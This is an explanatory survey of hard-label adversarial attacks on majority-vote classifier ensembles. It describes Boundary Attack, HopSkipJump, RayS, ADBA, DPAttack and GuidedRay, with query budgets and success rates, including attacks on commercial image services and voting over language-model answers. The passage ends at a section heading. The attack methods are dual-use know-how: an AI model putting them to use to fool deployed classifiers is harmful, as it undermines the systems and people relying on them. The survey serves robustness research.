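# Hard-label attacks on majority-vote ensembles and what vote margins reveal

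## What does a voting ensemble show an attacker?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed set, such as "cat" for a photograph. A majority-vote ensemble runs several classifiers, called voters, on the same input and returns the label that the most voters chose. An ensemble can correct individual errors because, if the voters make different mistakes, the rest can outvote the one that errs.

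Several fields use votes of this kind. Researchers have combined image classifiers by vote to make them harder to fool. In malware detection, dozens of antivirus engines may examine one file, and a security team can treat the file as malicious once enough of them flag it. People who use a language model often sample it several times and keep the most common answer, so the voters are repeated runs of one model rather than separate classifiers. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) ranks this practice among the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without retraining it.

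An attacker may try to make any of these systems give a wrong answer. How hard this is depends partly on the voters and partly on what the system returns with each answer.

### Adversarial examples and how to measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) describe an image network that correctly labels a tiger cat but labels it "bus" after a small, specific change to the pixel values. The attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular label. The problem is older than modern image networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces demonstrations against spam filters back to 2004.

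To say that an image has been altered "slightly", we need to measure the change. An image is a list of values, one for each pixel and colour, and the perturbation is the list of differences between the original $x$ and the altered version $x'$. Papers on these attacks often use two measures of its size. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, so it reflects the change as a whole. The L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single difference.

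Perturbation sizes in different norms are not comparable, because L2 and L-infinity can rank the same changes in opposite order. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L-infinity size of about 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms, so it is the smaller change in L2 but by far the larger in L-infinity.

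With a norm chosen, there are two ways to state the attacker's task. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, fix a limit $\epsilon$ and call $x'$ adversarial only if the label is wrong and the L-infinity distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, set no limit and look for the nearest input that changes the label:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x', x) \quad \text{such that } x' \text{ gets a different label.}$$

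Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a system still labels correctly after an attack that changes each input by no more than the fixed limit. Its value depends on the attack used, and a better attack can only lower it.

### Counting votes and adding scores

Write $F_i(x)$ for the label that voter $i$ gives to input $x$, with $n$ voters in all. The vote count for class $c$ is the number of voters who chose it, and the ensemble returns the class with the highest count:

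$$N_c(x) = \#\{\, i : F_i(x) = c \,\}, \qquad F(x) = \arg\max_c N_c(x).$$

Dividing $N_c$ by $n$ gives the vote share. The winner's count minus the runner-up's is the vote margin.

Strictly speaking, this is a plurality rule. If five voters split two, one, one and one, the label with two votes wins with 40% of the vote. Programmers still call it majority voting, and the documentation for mlxtend's *EnsembleVoteClassifier*, a Python tool for combining classifiers, states that it uses that name for both majority and plurality voting.

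Voting systems break ties in different ways. scikit-learn, a standard Python library for machine learning, picks the tied label that comes first in sort order. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) breaks ties at random when voting over repeated language-model answers. The choice matters a little for security because, if a system makes a new random pick for each query, an attacker who repeats the same query and gets two different labels has found a tie.

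A score-summing ensemble works differently, although people often call it voting too ("soft" voting, as against "hard"). Each member produces a score for every class, either a probability or the raw number behind it, called a logit. The ensemble adds up the scores and returns the class with the highest total. A worked example from scikit-learn's guide has three classifiers and three classes:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
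|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Class 2 has the highest average and would also win a vote two to one. If classifier 2 becomes more confident and gives 0.9 to class 1 and 0.05 to each of the others, the average for class 1 rises to 0.47 and the average for class 2 falls to 0.32. Averaging now picks class 1, but the vote is still two to one for class 2.

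Summing logits lets one confident member outweigh the others, which is a weakness under attack because a fooled network often gives its wrong answer with high confidence. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report this problem in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, which combined three image classifiers, each trained by a different method to resist adversarial examples. They tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and allowed changes of up to 8/255 per value. Summing the logits gave a robust accuracy of 51.9%. On the images built to attack the sum, two of the members taken alone were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, but the third was right only 48.8% of the time and pulled the total down. Counting votes instead gave 57.4% under the strongest attack on a vote that the team could devise.

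Voting has less of an advantage over summing scores when no member is much weaker than the rest. With five defences of nearly equal strength, Devvrit and colleagues got 57.9% from the best summed trio they tested and 59.17% from the best voting trio. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), which deals with image classifiers that carry a mathematical guarantee against small changes, found that summing scores did slightly better than voting in most of its comparisons. Voting is therefore not always the more robust design, but it does limit each member's influence to one vote, however confident that member is.

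A method's name is not a reliable guide to whether it counts votes or averages probabilities. A random forest is an ensemble of decision trees. In the original version each tree cast a vote, but the scikit-learn version averages the trees' probabilities.

### What comes back with each answer

Chen and colleagues sort attackers by what they can see. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its gradients, which show how a small change to the input would move each score. A score-based attacker sends inputs and gets back numbers such as class probabilities. A hard-label attacker, also called decision-based, gets only the winning label. A voting ensemble allows two more levels between scores and the label alone. The system can publish the vote count, or it can return a label but abstain (refuse to answer) when the vote is too close.

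Suppose five voters classify one photograph, three as "cat" and two as "dog". The ensemble abstains unless at least four voters agree. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Level of access | What the attacker gets for this photograph | Possible answers with two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Internals | Every voter's weights and gradients, and so everything below | No fixed number |
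| Scores | Each voter's probability for "cat": 0.90, 0.80, 0.52, 0.30, 0.10 | No fixed number |
| Vote count | "Cat" 3, "dog" 2 | 6 |
| Label with abstention | No answer | 3 |
| Label only | "Cat" | 2 |

An attacker who sees the scores knows that the third voter, at 0.52, is close to switching and that its switch would change the result. An attacker who sees only the count knows that one switch is enough, but not which voter is close to switching. The abstention still reveals that the vote was close. The label "cat" alone reveals very little, because the system would have returned the same label for a five-to-zero vote.

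The difference grows once the attacker starts changing the photograph. If all five voters initially say "cat", the vote may slip to four against one, then three against two, before "dog" wins. An attacker who sees the count can follow each lost vote, while one who sees only labels gets "cat" until the last step and can't tell whether the earlier changes helped. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) identifies this as the central difficulty of working from labels, because the answer changes only at or near the decision boundary, the set of inputs where one label gives way to another. Practical hard-label attacks therefore search almost entirely there.

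Tests on single classifiers offer some evidence that an attacker's level of access matters. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) ran eleven attacks, none with access to model internals, against eight models. Square Attack, which uses scores, produced the lowest robust accuracy on five of the eight. The attacks also differ in method, so access to scores may not fully explain this result. A vote count is also coarser than a probability, so the result may not apply to attacks that use vote counts.

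Some deployed systems reveal much more than a label, although Brendel and colleagues argued for studying label-only attacks because such systems rarely give out scores. VirusTotal, a service that has many antivirus engines scan files submitted by the public, reports how many engines consider a file harmful, along with each engine's finding. The sample in VirusTotal's *Reports* has 44 out of 60. The final verdict often comes from the customer's side. Palo Alto Networks' *VirusTotal* integration, since deprecated, called a file malicious when the number of detections passed a threshold the customer could set, rather than going by which label had the most votes.

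Defenders already use such counts to measure difficulty, and malware authors can read them too. *AndroTruth* (2025), a collection of Android malware for research, uses the number of detecting engines as a proxy for how hard a family is to catch. More than 42 engines flag even the hardest Cookiethief samples, while some Gigabud samples evade every engine.

Systems have good reasons to report vote counts and to abstain. Users of language models commonly take agreement among repeated answers as a sign of confidence, although *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement had a positive but weak correlation with correctness in all twelve combinations it tested, never above 0.6. In image classification, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020) treats disagreement among the members as a warning that the input is either hard or tampered with. NIST describes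 a commercial ensemble for detecting phishing pages that passes uncertain cases to human analysts.

### Why a vote looked like protection

An attacker has to fool only one model to beat a single classifier, but must fool three with the same altered input to overturn a unanimous five-voter ensemble. In general, if the vote margin is $m$ and every voter that switches moves from the winner to the runner-up, $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor + 1$ voters must switch to change the result outright. That is three voters for a margin of five and one for the three-to-two photograph above.

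Probability theory makes the hope look better still. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) considers $k$ voters, with $k$ odd, drawn from a large set of models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one. Suppose an attack fools each voter with probability at most $p$, where $p$ is below one half, and suppose the failures are independent. Then the chance that it fools a majority is at most

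$$\left( 2\sqrt{p(1-p)} \right)^k .$$

For $p = 0.2$, the bound is $0.8^k$, which is about 0.33 with five voters and under 0.004 with 25. It is loose, and the exact value for five voters is just under 0.06.

The first bound assumes that voters fail independently. The same work gives a second bound for voters whose failures are correlated, and this one does not shrink to zero as voters are added. With $p = 0.2$ and a correlation of 0.5 between any two voters, it levels off at about 0.47. A single voter fails only 20% of the time, so the guarantee is worthless in this case, though the ensemble's actual failure rate may be lower than the bound.

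There is some evidence that differences between models help. The researchers attacked the best decision tree for each of six datasets, then tried the resulting inputs on the other trees in the set. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's resisted these inputs better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets. But that attack targeted only one tree. An attacker who can query the whole ensemble can search for a change that fools three voters together, and failures that look independent under one attack may not be independent under another. Early results were also a reason to expect less from ensembles, since Devvrit and colleagues list three ensemble defences, one of them a majority vote, that later attacks defeated.

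### The two costs of an attack

Whether a vote protects a system depends on how large a perturbation an outside attacker needs and how many queries it takes to find one. A large perturbation is easy to notice, and an extreme one turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A query is one input sent to the system together with the answer that comes back. Sending an input to an ensemble of fifty voters counts as one query, though the owner has to run fifty classifiers to answer it.

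Chen and colleagues give practical reasons for counting queries. Services limit the rate of queries (Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote), many charge for each one, and a system can treat a burst of near-identical inputs as fraud. Researchers therefore set a query budget, the maximum number of queries per attacked input. Yuan and colleagues report results at budgets from 500 to 5,000, and NIST says successful recent attacks typically use fewer than 1,000 queries.

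The size of the smallest successful change means little without the number of queries used to find it, and vice versa. A hard-label attack usually starts from a large change that already works and uses its queries to shrink it, so almost any system looks robust if the query limit is low enough. If a defence only slows the shrinking, an attacker can overcome it with more queries. Real protection would keep the smallest successful change larger however many queries the attacker makes. Majority voting might do either. Publishing the vote counts mainly affects how many queries an attack needs, because the counts don't move the decision boundary and can only help an attacker find the nearest point on it sooner.

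Does returning only the label protect a majority-vote ensemble from attack? If the system also returns the vote count, how much does that help an attacker?

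## How can an attack work with nothing but the winning label?

A hard-label attacker needs only one fact from each query: whether the system mislabelled the input. For an original input $x$ and an altered version $x'$, write the answer as

$$\phi(x') = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the system mislabels } x', \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In a targeted attack, $+1$ means that the system returned the label the attacker wants. Every algorithm in this section uses only these yes-or-no answers, so the same code works against one neural network or fifty voters, and the attacker doesn't have to know which it is. Brendel and colleagues point out that their attack accepts any yes-or-no criterion, provided the attacker can first find one input that meets it. In speech recognition, for example, the criterion could be a certain rate of wrongly transcribed words.

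### Finding the boundary

A first mislabelled image is easy to find when any wrong label will do. Brendel and colleagues redraw every pixel at random until the label differs from the original's. Chen and colleagues blend the original with random noise and raise the share of noise until the label changes. A targeted attack usually starts from a real image that already gets the target label. The starting perturbation is very large in every case, and the starting image may be nothing but random noise or a photograph of something else.

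The basic way to find a mislabelled image closer to the original is binary search. The attacker draws a straight line between the original image and a mislabelled one and queries the midpoint. If the system mislabels the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new mislabelled end of the line; otherwise it becomes the new correctly labelled end. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries locate the change of label to within about a thousandth of the line's original length. The attacker can therefore measure the distance from the original image to that change using only the winning labels.

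Binary search along one random line is still a poor attack. Brendel and colleagues say that it gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than other attacks do, and geometry explains why. If the boundary were flat, the shortest path to it would be at right angles, but in an image with 3,072 values almost every random direction runs nearly parallel to it. A typical random line would meet the boundary more than 50 times farther away than the nearest point, and half of all lines would never meet it. The attacker therefore has to find a good direction, and hard-label attacks differ mainly in how they find one.

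### Boundary Attack: a random walk

Brendel and colleagues introduced Boundary Attack in 2017 as the first effective hard-label attack on large image networks. It starts from a mislabelled image and repeats two moves:

1. Take a small random step sideways, which changes the image but keeps its distance from the original the same. Query the result. If the system now gives the correct label, discard the step and draw another.
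2. If the image is still mislabelled, take a small step straight towards the original and query again. Keep the step only if the image stays mislabelled.

The attack adjusts both step sizes as it goes. Close to a flat boundary, about half the random sideways steps should stay on the mislabelled side. If far fewer than half do, the boundary curves at that scale, and the attack shortens the sideways step. If half or more do, it lengthens the step. The inward step also grows or shrinks with its success rate. It must shrink as the image nears the original, and the attack has converged once the inward step is close to zero.

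This simple procedure uses only the winning label, yet it found perturbations about as small as those from attacks that use a network's gradients. Brendel and colleagues measured the median squared change per pixel value on 1,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10, the median was $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$ for their attack, compared with $5.8 \times 10^{-6}$ for DeepFool and $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for the Carlini-Wagner attack, two strong white-box attacks. On an ImageNet network, the median for their attack was $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$, between DeepFool's $1.9 \times 10^{-7}$ and Carlini-Wagner's $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$.

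Seeing only the winning label made Boundary Attack slow. In *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) ran it on an ImageNet network, where it used about 123,000 queries per image to reach an average L2 distance of 5.98 and about 261,000 to reach 3.77. The Carlini-Wagner attack reached 1.94 on the same network. Much of the waste comes from rejected steps. When a step leads back to a correct label, Boundary Attack discards the information it gives about where the boundary lies.

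### Opt attack: measuring the distance in each direction

Cheng and colleagues replaced the random walk with an ordinary minimisation problem. For a direction $\theta$, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance an attacker must travel from the original image before the label changes:

$$g(\theta) = \min \left\{ \lambda > 0 : \phi\!\left( x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\lVert \theta \rVert} \right) = +1 \right\}.$$

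The best adversarial example lies in the direction that makes $g$ smallest. A minimiser can search for this direction because $g$ is a real number that usually changes only slightly when the direction does, whereas the label jumps from one value to another. $g$ often behaves this way even when the classifier is built from hard yes-or-no splits, and Cheng and colleagues also used the attack on an ensemble of decision trees.

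Their program, Opt attack, finds $g(\theta)$ by binary search. To learn which way to turn, it nudges the direction by a small multiple $\beta$ of a random vector $u$ and measures the distance again:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(\theta + \beta u) - g(\theta)}{\beta} \, u .$$

If the nudge increased the distance, this estimate points along $u$ and the attack turns the other way. A single estimate is very noisy in high dimensions, so the program averages 20 of them before each turn. It saves some queries by starting each search near the last known distance and moving outwards or inwards by 1% at a time until two points lie on either side of the boundary. Even so, each turn takes 21 distance measurements, and each measurement takes several queries.

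The new formulation gave hard-label attacks their first convergence guarantee. If the slope of $g$ changes at a bounded rate and the binary searches are precise enough, the average squared slope falls below $\delta^2$ within a number of turns proportional to $d/\delta^2$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. A slope near zero means that no small turn helps much, but there could still be a much closer point in a very different direction.

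A later version, Sign-OPT, needs far fewer queries for each measurement. According to Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, it records only whether each nudge makes the distance longer or shorter, then adds up the random vectors with the matching signs, typically 200 of them. Each sign takes only one query. The attacker goes the old distance in the new direction, and if the label there is wrong, the boundary is closer in that direction.

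### HopSkipJump: estimating which way the boundary faces

HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues published in 2019, makes use of the failed steps that Boundary Attack discards. Its aim is to learn the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing into the mislabelled side. For a classifier with scores, this is the direction of the gradient of

$$S(x') = \max_{c \neq c_0} F_c(x') - F_{c_0}(x'),$$

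where $c_0$ is the original label and $F_c$ is the score of class $c$. (In this formula $F_c$ is a score inside one model, not a voter's label.) $S$ is positive when the model mislabels the image and zero on the boundary. The attacker sees only its sign, which is $\phi$.

Each round $t$ of the L2 version has three parts.

1. Run a binary search between the current mislabelled image and the original, and stop just on the mislabelled side of the boundary, at $x_t$.
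2. Draw $B$ random vectors $u_1, \dots, u_B$ of length 1. Add a tiny multiple $\delta$ of each to $x_t$, query the $B$ results, and average the vectors, counting each as $+1$ or $-1$ according to the answer:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b .$$

3. Move from $x_t$ in the direction of $\hat{v}$. The first length to try is the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$. If the image there gets the correct label, halve the length until it doesn't. Then start the next round.

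A two-dimensional example shows why the average works. Suppose the boundary is a vertical line with the mislabelled side on the right, and the four vectors are (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8), (−0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first two lead to wrong labels, so they are multiplied by $+1$. The other two lead to correct labels, so they are multiplied by $-1$, which reverses them to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The average of the four is (0.7, 0), which points straight to the right. These vectors were chosen so that their vertical parts cancel exactly. With random vectors, the vertical parts cancel only roughly, but the cancellation improves as the number of vectors grows.

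The step and the next binary search together bring the image closer to the original. If the line from the original to $x_t$ meets the boundary at a slant, the attack moves away from the boundary at a right angle, then heads straight back toward the original and crosses the boundary at a point nearer to it. Progress stops when the line meets the boundary at a right angle, because then no small move along the boundary brings the image closer.

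Chen and colleagues found that the plain average has a weakness. Binary search always leaves $x_t$ slightly inside the mislabelled region, so more than half of the random vectors tend to give $+1$. In the extreme case all of them do, and $\hat{v}$ is then just an average of random vectors, which means nothing. The remedy is to subtract the mean answer $\bar{\phi}$ before weighting:

$$\hat{v} = \frac{1}{B-1} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left( \phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar{\phi} \right) u_b .$$

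If every answer is $+1$, this version gives zero instead of a random direction. The size of $\delta$ matters for a similar reason. If $\delta$ is smaller than the gap that binary search left, no vector crosses the boundary, but if it is large, the boundary may curve within that distance. The program sets $\delta$ to the current perturbation size divided by $d$.

Estimating the direction takes most of the queries. For a CIFAR-10 image, binary search needs 18 queries to reach the recommended precision, while the direction estimate needs $100\sqrt{t}$ queries in round $t$. An attack limited to 1,000 queries can therefore run for only about five rounds.

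### What the theorems assume

Chen and colleagues proved three results about this procedure. The first concerns an idealised attacker who knows the true gradient of $S$ and faces only two classes. It assumes that $S$ is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a bounded rate, and that the gradient never shrinks to zero on the boundary. If each step equals the current distance times $t^{-q}$, for some $q$ between ½ and 1, the line from the original to the current point approaches a right angle with the boundary. The attack therefore converges to a stationary point, but this may not be the nearest point of the boundary.

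The second result concerns the estimate from labels. If $x_t$ lies exactly on the boundary and the gradient of $S$ changes at a rate of at most $L$ nearby, the expected estimate makes an angle with the true gradient whose cosine is at least

$$1 - \frac{9 L^2 \delta^2 d^2}{8 \lVert \nabla S(x_t) \rVert^2}.$$

As $\delta$ shrinks, the cosine approaches 1, so the estimate points the right way on average. The third result is that subtracting the mean makes the estimate less noisy when the answers are lopsided by more than roughly $1/\sqrt{B}$.

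These results guide the attack's design but do not fully guarantee the finished attack. The program uses estimated gradients, and its step rule sets $q = ½$, an endpoint that the first theorem's range excludes. The smoothness conditions also apply to $S$, which the attacker can't inspect. A vote margin changes in whole votes, so it has no useful gradient when used in place of $S$. The attack will still run on a voting ensemble, but the usefulness of its estimates depends on the shape of the boundary that the votes create.

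### The 2019 comparison

Chen and colleagues compared their attack with the two earlier ones, using the public code for each. They attacked single networks of a common design called ResNet, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The numbers are median L2 distances for untargeted attacks, so lower is better for the attacker.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 | ImageNet, 1,000 queries | 5,000 | 20,000 |
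|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| Opt attack | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

A distance of 0.56 on CIFAR-10 is an average change of less than 3/255 per value. Distances on ImageNet are larger partly because its images have 49 times as many values. HopSkipJump was ahead at every query budget. Of the other two, Opt attack was ahead at 1,000 and 5,000 queries, but Boundary Attack had overtaken it by 20,000. Cheng and colleagues had found Opt attack more efficient than Boundary Attack in tests that ran to much larger budgets and reported averages instead of medians.

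Targeted attacks were much harder. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump's median distance for a targeted attack was 71.99 after 1,000 queries and still 10.95 after 20,000. On CIFAR-10, though, 5,000 to 10,000 queries brought targeted perturbations down to about the size that the Carlini-Wagner attack achieves with full access to the model.

### Attacks that skip the gradient estimate

Since HopSkipJump uses most of its queries to estimate a direction, later researchers looked for ways to avoid this estimate. *SurFree* (2020) presents an attack that treats the boundary near the current image as flat and uses that geometry to choose where to query next. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, reports that SurFree's perturbations shrank faster than those of two rival attacks, most clearly in the first 750 queries.

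*RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) takes advantage of the L-infinity norm, which measures only the largest change to any pixel value. An attack with a limit of $r$ can therefore change every value by $r$, and strong white-box attacks under this norm often do. RayS considers only images of the form $x + r d$, where $d$ contains a sign for each value that determines whether to raise or lower it. It searches for the sign pattern that changes the label at the smallest $r$.

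There are $2^{3072}$ sign patterns for a CIFAR-10 image, so the attack has to search them in a sensible order.

- It begins with all signs positive, which brightens the whole image, and finds the smallest working $r$ by binary search.
- It flips all the signs in the first half of the list. If the new pattern works at a smaller $r$, it keeps the flip. Otherwise it undoes it. Then it does the same with the second half.
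- It moves on to quarters, eighths and so on, until the blocks are single values, the queries run out or $r$ falls within the limit.

One query at the current best $r$ is enough to reject a flip that doesn't help, and only a flip that passes needs a binary search. Flipping whole blocks works because neighbouring pixels often need to move in the same direction.

Guessing at random instead would take far too many queries. Liu and colleagues derive a bound on how many random sign patterns it takes to find one that aligns even slightly with the gradient, with a cosine of 0.1. For a CIFAR-10 image and an even chance of success, the bound is about 15 trillion. This bound is loose, but a normal approximation still gives about 50 million, which is also too many for any attacker to try. Liu and colleagues also prove that the block-by-block search moves towards the signs of the true gradient, as long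 as it picks nearly the best block at each level. In effect, the search uses labels to recover the signs that a simple white-box attack would compute directly from the model.

Chen and Gu also used RayS to check for defences that only look robust. They tested several recent defences that had appeared to reach record robust accuracy under projected gradient descent, the standard white-box attack. Under RayS, their robust accuracy was as much as 28% lower. A defence can hide or scramble its gradients without moving its boundary, but this does not affect RayS, which never uses gradients. Voting also hides gradients, so a voting ensemble that withstands a gradient attack still needs a test that does not use them.

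### How many queries it takes now

The most effective recent untargeted attacks build on RayS. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ADBA* that RayS spends queries on measuring exact distances, although it only needs to know which of two sign patterns is better. Their attack flips two neighbouring blocks separately and tries both patterns at the same perturbation size. If both change the label, it tries a smaller size, and if neither does, it tries a larger one. Suppose both succeed at 0.30, both fail at 0.15, and only the second succeeds at 0.225. The second pattern is better, and the attack moves on without measuring either distance exactly.

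The number of queries this takes depends on the sizes the attack tries. If each pattern succeeds at a given size with probability $a$, independently of the other, then exactly one of them succeeds with probability $2a(1-a)$, which is largest, at one half, when $a$ is one half. An improved version of ADBA therefore picks the size that would split past distances evenly. It should need two tries on average, at two queries per try, while a binary search to within 0.001 takes about ten queries. In tests on six ImageNet networks, it used between 3.4 and 3.9 queries per comparison.

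Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images on each of the six networks, with an L-infinity limit of 0.05 (about 13/255) and a budget of 10,000 queries. The improved version succeeded on at least 99.5% of images for every network, with a median of 115 to 273 queries. RayS succeeded on at least 98.8%, with medians from 295 to 721. Label-only attacks therefore nearly always succeeded on undefended networks, and they differed mainly in how many queries they needed.

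Liu and colleagues reduced the number further with DPAttack, which changes where the search begins. Without using any queries, it measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies within the original image, generates random noise with the same profile, and keeps only the noise's signs. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median perturbation size needed along this starting pattern was 0.069, compared with 0.53 for RayS's starting pattern, so many images are almost within the limit before the search begins. DPAttack then flips runs of equal signs together instead of dividing the image into equal blocks. The next table shows the share of 200 images that each attack changed successfully on that network, again with a limit of 0.05.

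| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Liu and colleagues argue that the start is good because networks are most sensitive to the frequencies that vary most in ordinary images. Their measurements support this unevenly. For ResNet-50, the correlation was above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 in brightness, so the start may work for another reason, such as the blocky patterns it produces.

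The newer results in the HopSkipJump column probably understate what the attack can do when well tuned. Chen and colleagues reported a median L-infinity distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on the same type of network, so more than half of their images were well within 0.05. Liu and colleagues got 21% at that budget, and Wang and colleagues got 12.7% with twice as many queries. HopSkipJump has separate versions for L2 and L-infinity, and the newer papers may have scored the L2 version in L-infinity, which would make it look weak. Even when well tuned, HopSkipJump would still be far behind RayS and its successors at small budgets.

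DPAttack also needed few queries outside the laboratory. Liu and colleagues tried it on four commercial image-labelling services, with the same limit of 0.05, and it succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average per success. A large model trained on image-caption pairs was more resistant, with the attack succeeding on 78.5% of images within 1,000 queries and 88.5% within 3,000.

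Some attackers can also use outside knowledge. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* includes a variant, PARS-OPT, that uses the gradients of a substitute model on the attacker's own machine to improve its guesses about the target. The substitute helps less when it differs a lot from the target, and Liu and colleagues note that performance drops sharply when the two have different architectures.

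### Where labels alone still fall short

An attack still needs many queries when it must produce a particular wrong label. Yuan and colleagues attribute much of this to the first step, because RayS's all-positive sign pattern may never lead to the chosen class, however large the change. Their targeted attack, GuidedRay, takes an image of the target class, varies it by cropping, rotating, recolouring or adding noise, and records whether each pixel value in the original image would have to rise or fall to match it. It tests each resulting sign pattern with one query. Once a pattern produces the target label, GuidedRay continues as RayS does.

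On a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 0.03, GuidedRay reached the chosen label for 31.3% of images within 1,000 queries and 81.0% within 5,000. Within 5,000 queries, the best competing attack succeeded on 69.5% of images and RayS on 38.9%. On ImageNet, although the limit was looser at 0.2, GuidedRay succeeded on 40.2% of images within 5,000 queries and RayS on none. Giving the attacker 30 images of the target class instead of one raised GuidedRay's rate to 77.4%.

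Results are less clear-cut on a different task. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* tested classifiers that decide whether a bubble on a paper ballot is blank or filled. With 10,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 16/255, ADBA cut the robust accuracy of a small ResNet to 27.0%, and RayS cut it to 41.6%. The score-based Square Attack cut it to 0.4%, but with 60,000 queries. On most of the other models, ADBA left robust accuracy at almost exactly 50%. Half of the test images were blank and half were filled, so an attack that succeeded on every image of one kind and none of the other would give this figure. The perturbations were also fragile. After the researchers printed and scanned the altered ballots and cleaned up the scans, six of the eight classifiers read every ADBA image correctly.

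The greatest obstacle is a model trained to resist small changes. The standard method, adversarial training, adds correctly labeled adversarial examples to the training data. Against a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, Liu and colleagues found success rates with 1,000 queries of 20.5% for RayS, 20.0% for ADBA and 22.5% for the better version of DPAttack. On a robustly trained ImageNet network, the rates were 44.5%, 45.0% and 50.5%. The advances that had sharply reduced the number of queries needed on ordinary networks made little difference on these. Yuan and colleagues reported a success rate of only 5.7% for targeted attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 5,000 queries, compared with 81.0% on the ordinary one.

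## What does voting change about the boundary the attacker follows?

Hard-label attacks run unchanged on a majority-vote ensemble, but voting can change the boundary they follow. It can alter how far the boundary lies from the original input, which limits how small a perturbation the attacker can find. It can also alter the boundary's shape, which affects how many queries the search takes. Much of this follows from the voting rule alone. The pivotal-voter argument, the three-voter example and the account of corners are derived from that rule and are not published findings.

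### Where the ensemble errs

Take two classes and an odd number of voters $n$, so that no vote can tie. Write $E_i$ for the set of inputs that voter $i$ mislabels. The ensemble errs wherever at least $m = (n+1)/2$ voters err. With three voters, $m$ is two, and the ensemble's error region is

$$E = (E_1 \cap E_2) \cup (E_1 \cap E_3) \cup (E_2 \cap E_3).$$

In general, $E$ is a union of overlaps, one for each group of $m$ voters. There are 10 such groups among 5 voters and 5,200,300 among 25. Many overlaps may be empty or far from a given input, but the attacker needs only one that is close. Jonas and Evans (2020) call this risk joint vulnerability in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* and argue that an ensemble defends well only if its members are vulnerable in different places.

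Two voters can each be easy to fool even when no nearby input fools both. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three voting decision trees. One feature of the input has the value 11, and the attacker can change it by at most 2. Tree A errs if the value falls to 10 or below, tree B errs if it rises above 12, and the attacker cannot fool tree C. The attacker can fool A or B but not both at once, so the majority vote stays correct.

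Such interactions make an ensemble hard to analyse, even for its owner. For tree ensembles in general, deciding whether any perturbation within a limit succeeds is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Calzavara and colleagues avoid this problem by training trees whose thresholds on any shared feature are more than twice the limit apart. A change to one feature can then affect only one tree, so the owner can check the trees separately and combine the results. In the team's tests of ordinary random forests, every pair of trees violated this condition, because trees reuse the same important features and often the same thresholds.

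With more than two classes, the correct label can still win when most voters err, as long as their votes are split among different wrong labels. The ensemble's error region is then only part of the union of the overlaps where most voters err.

### The pivotal voter

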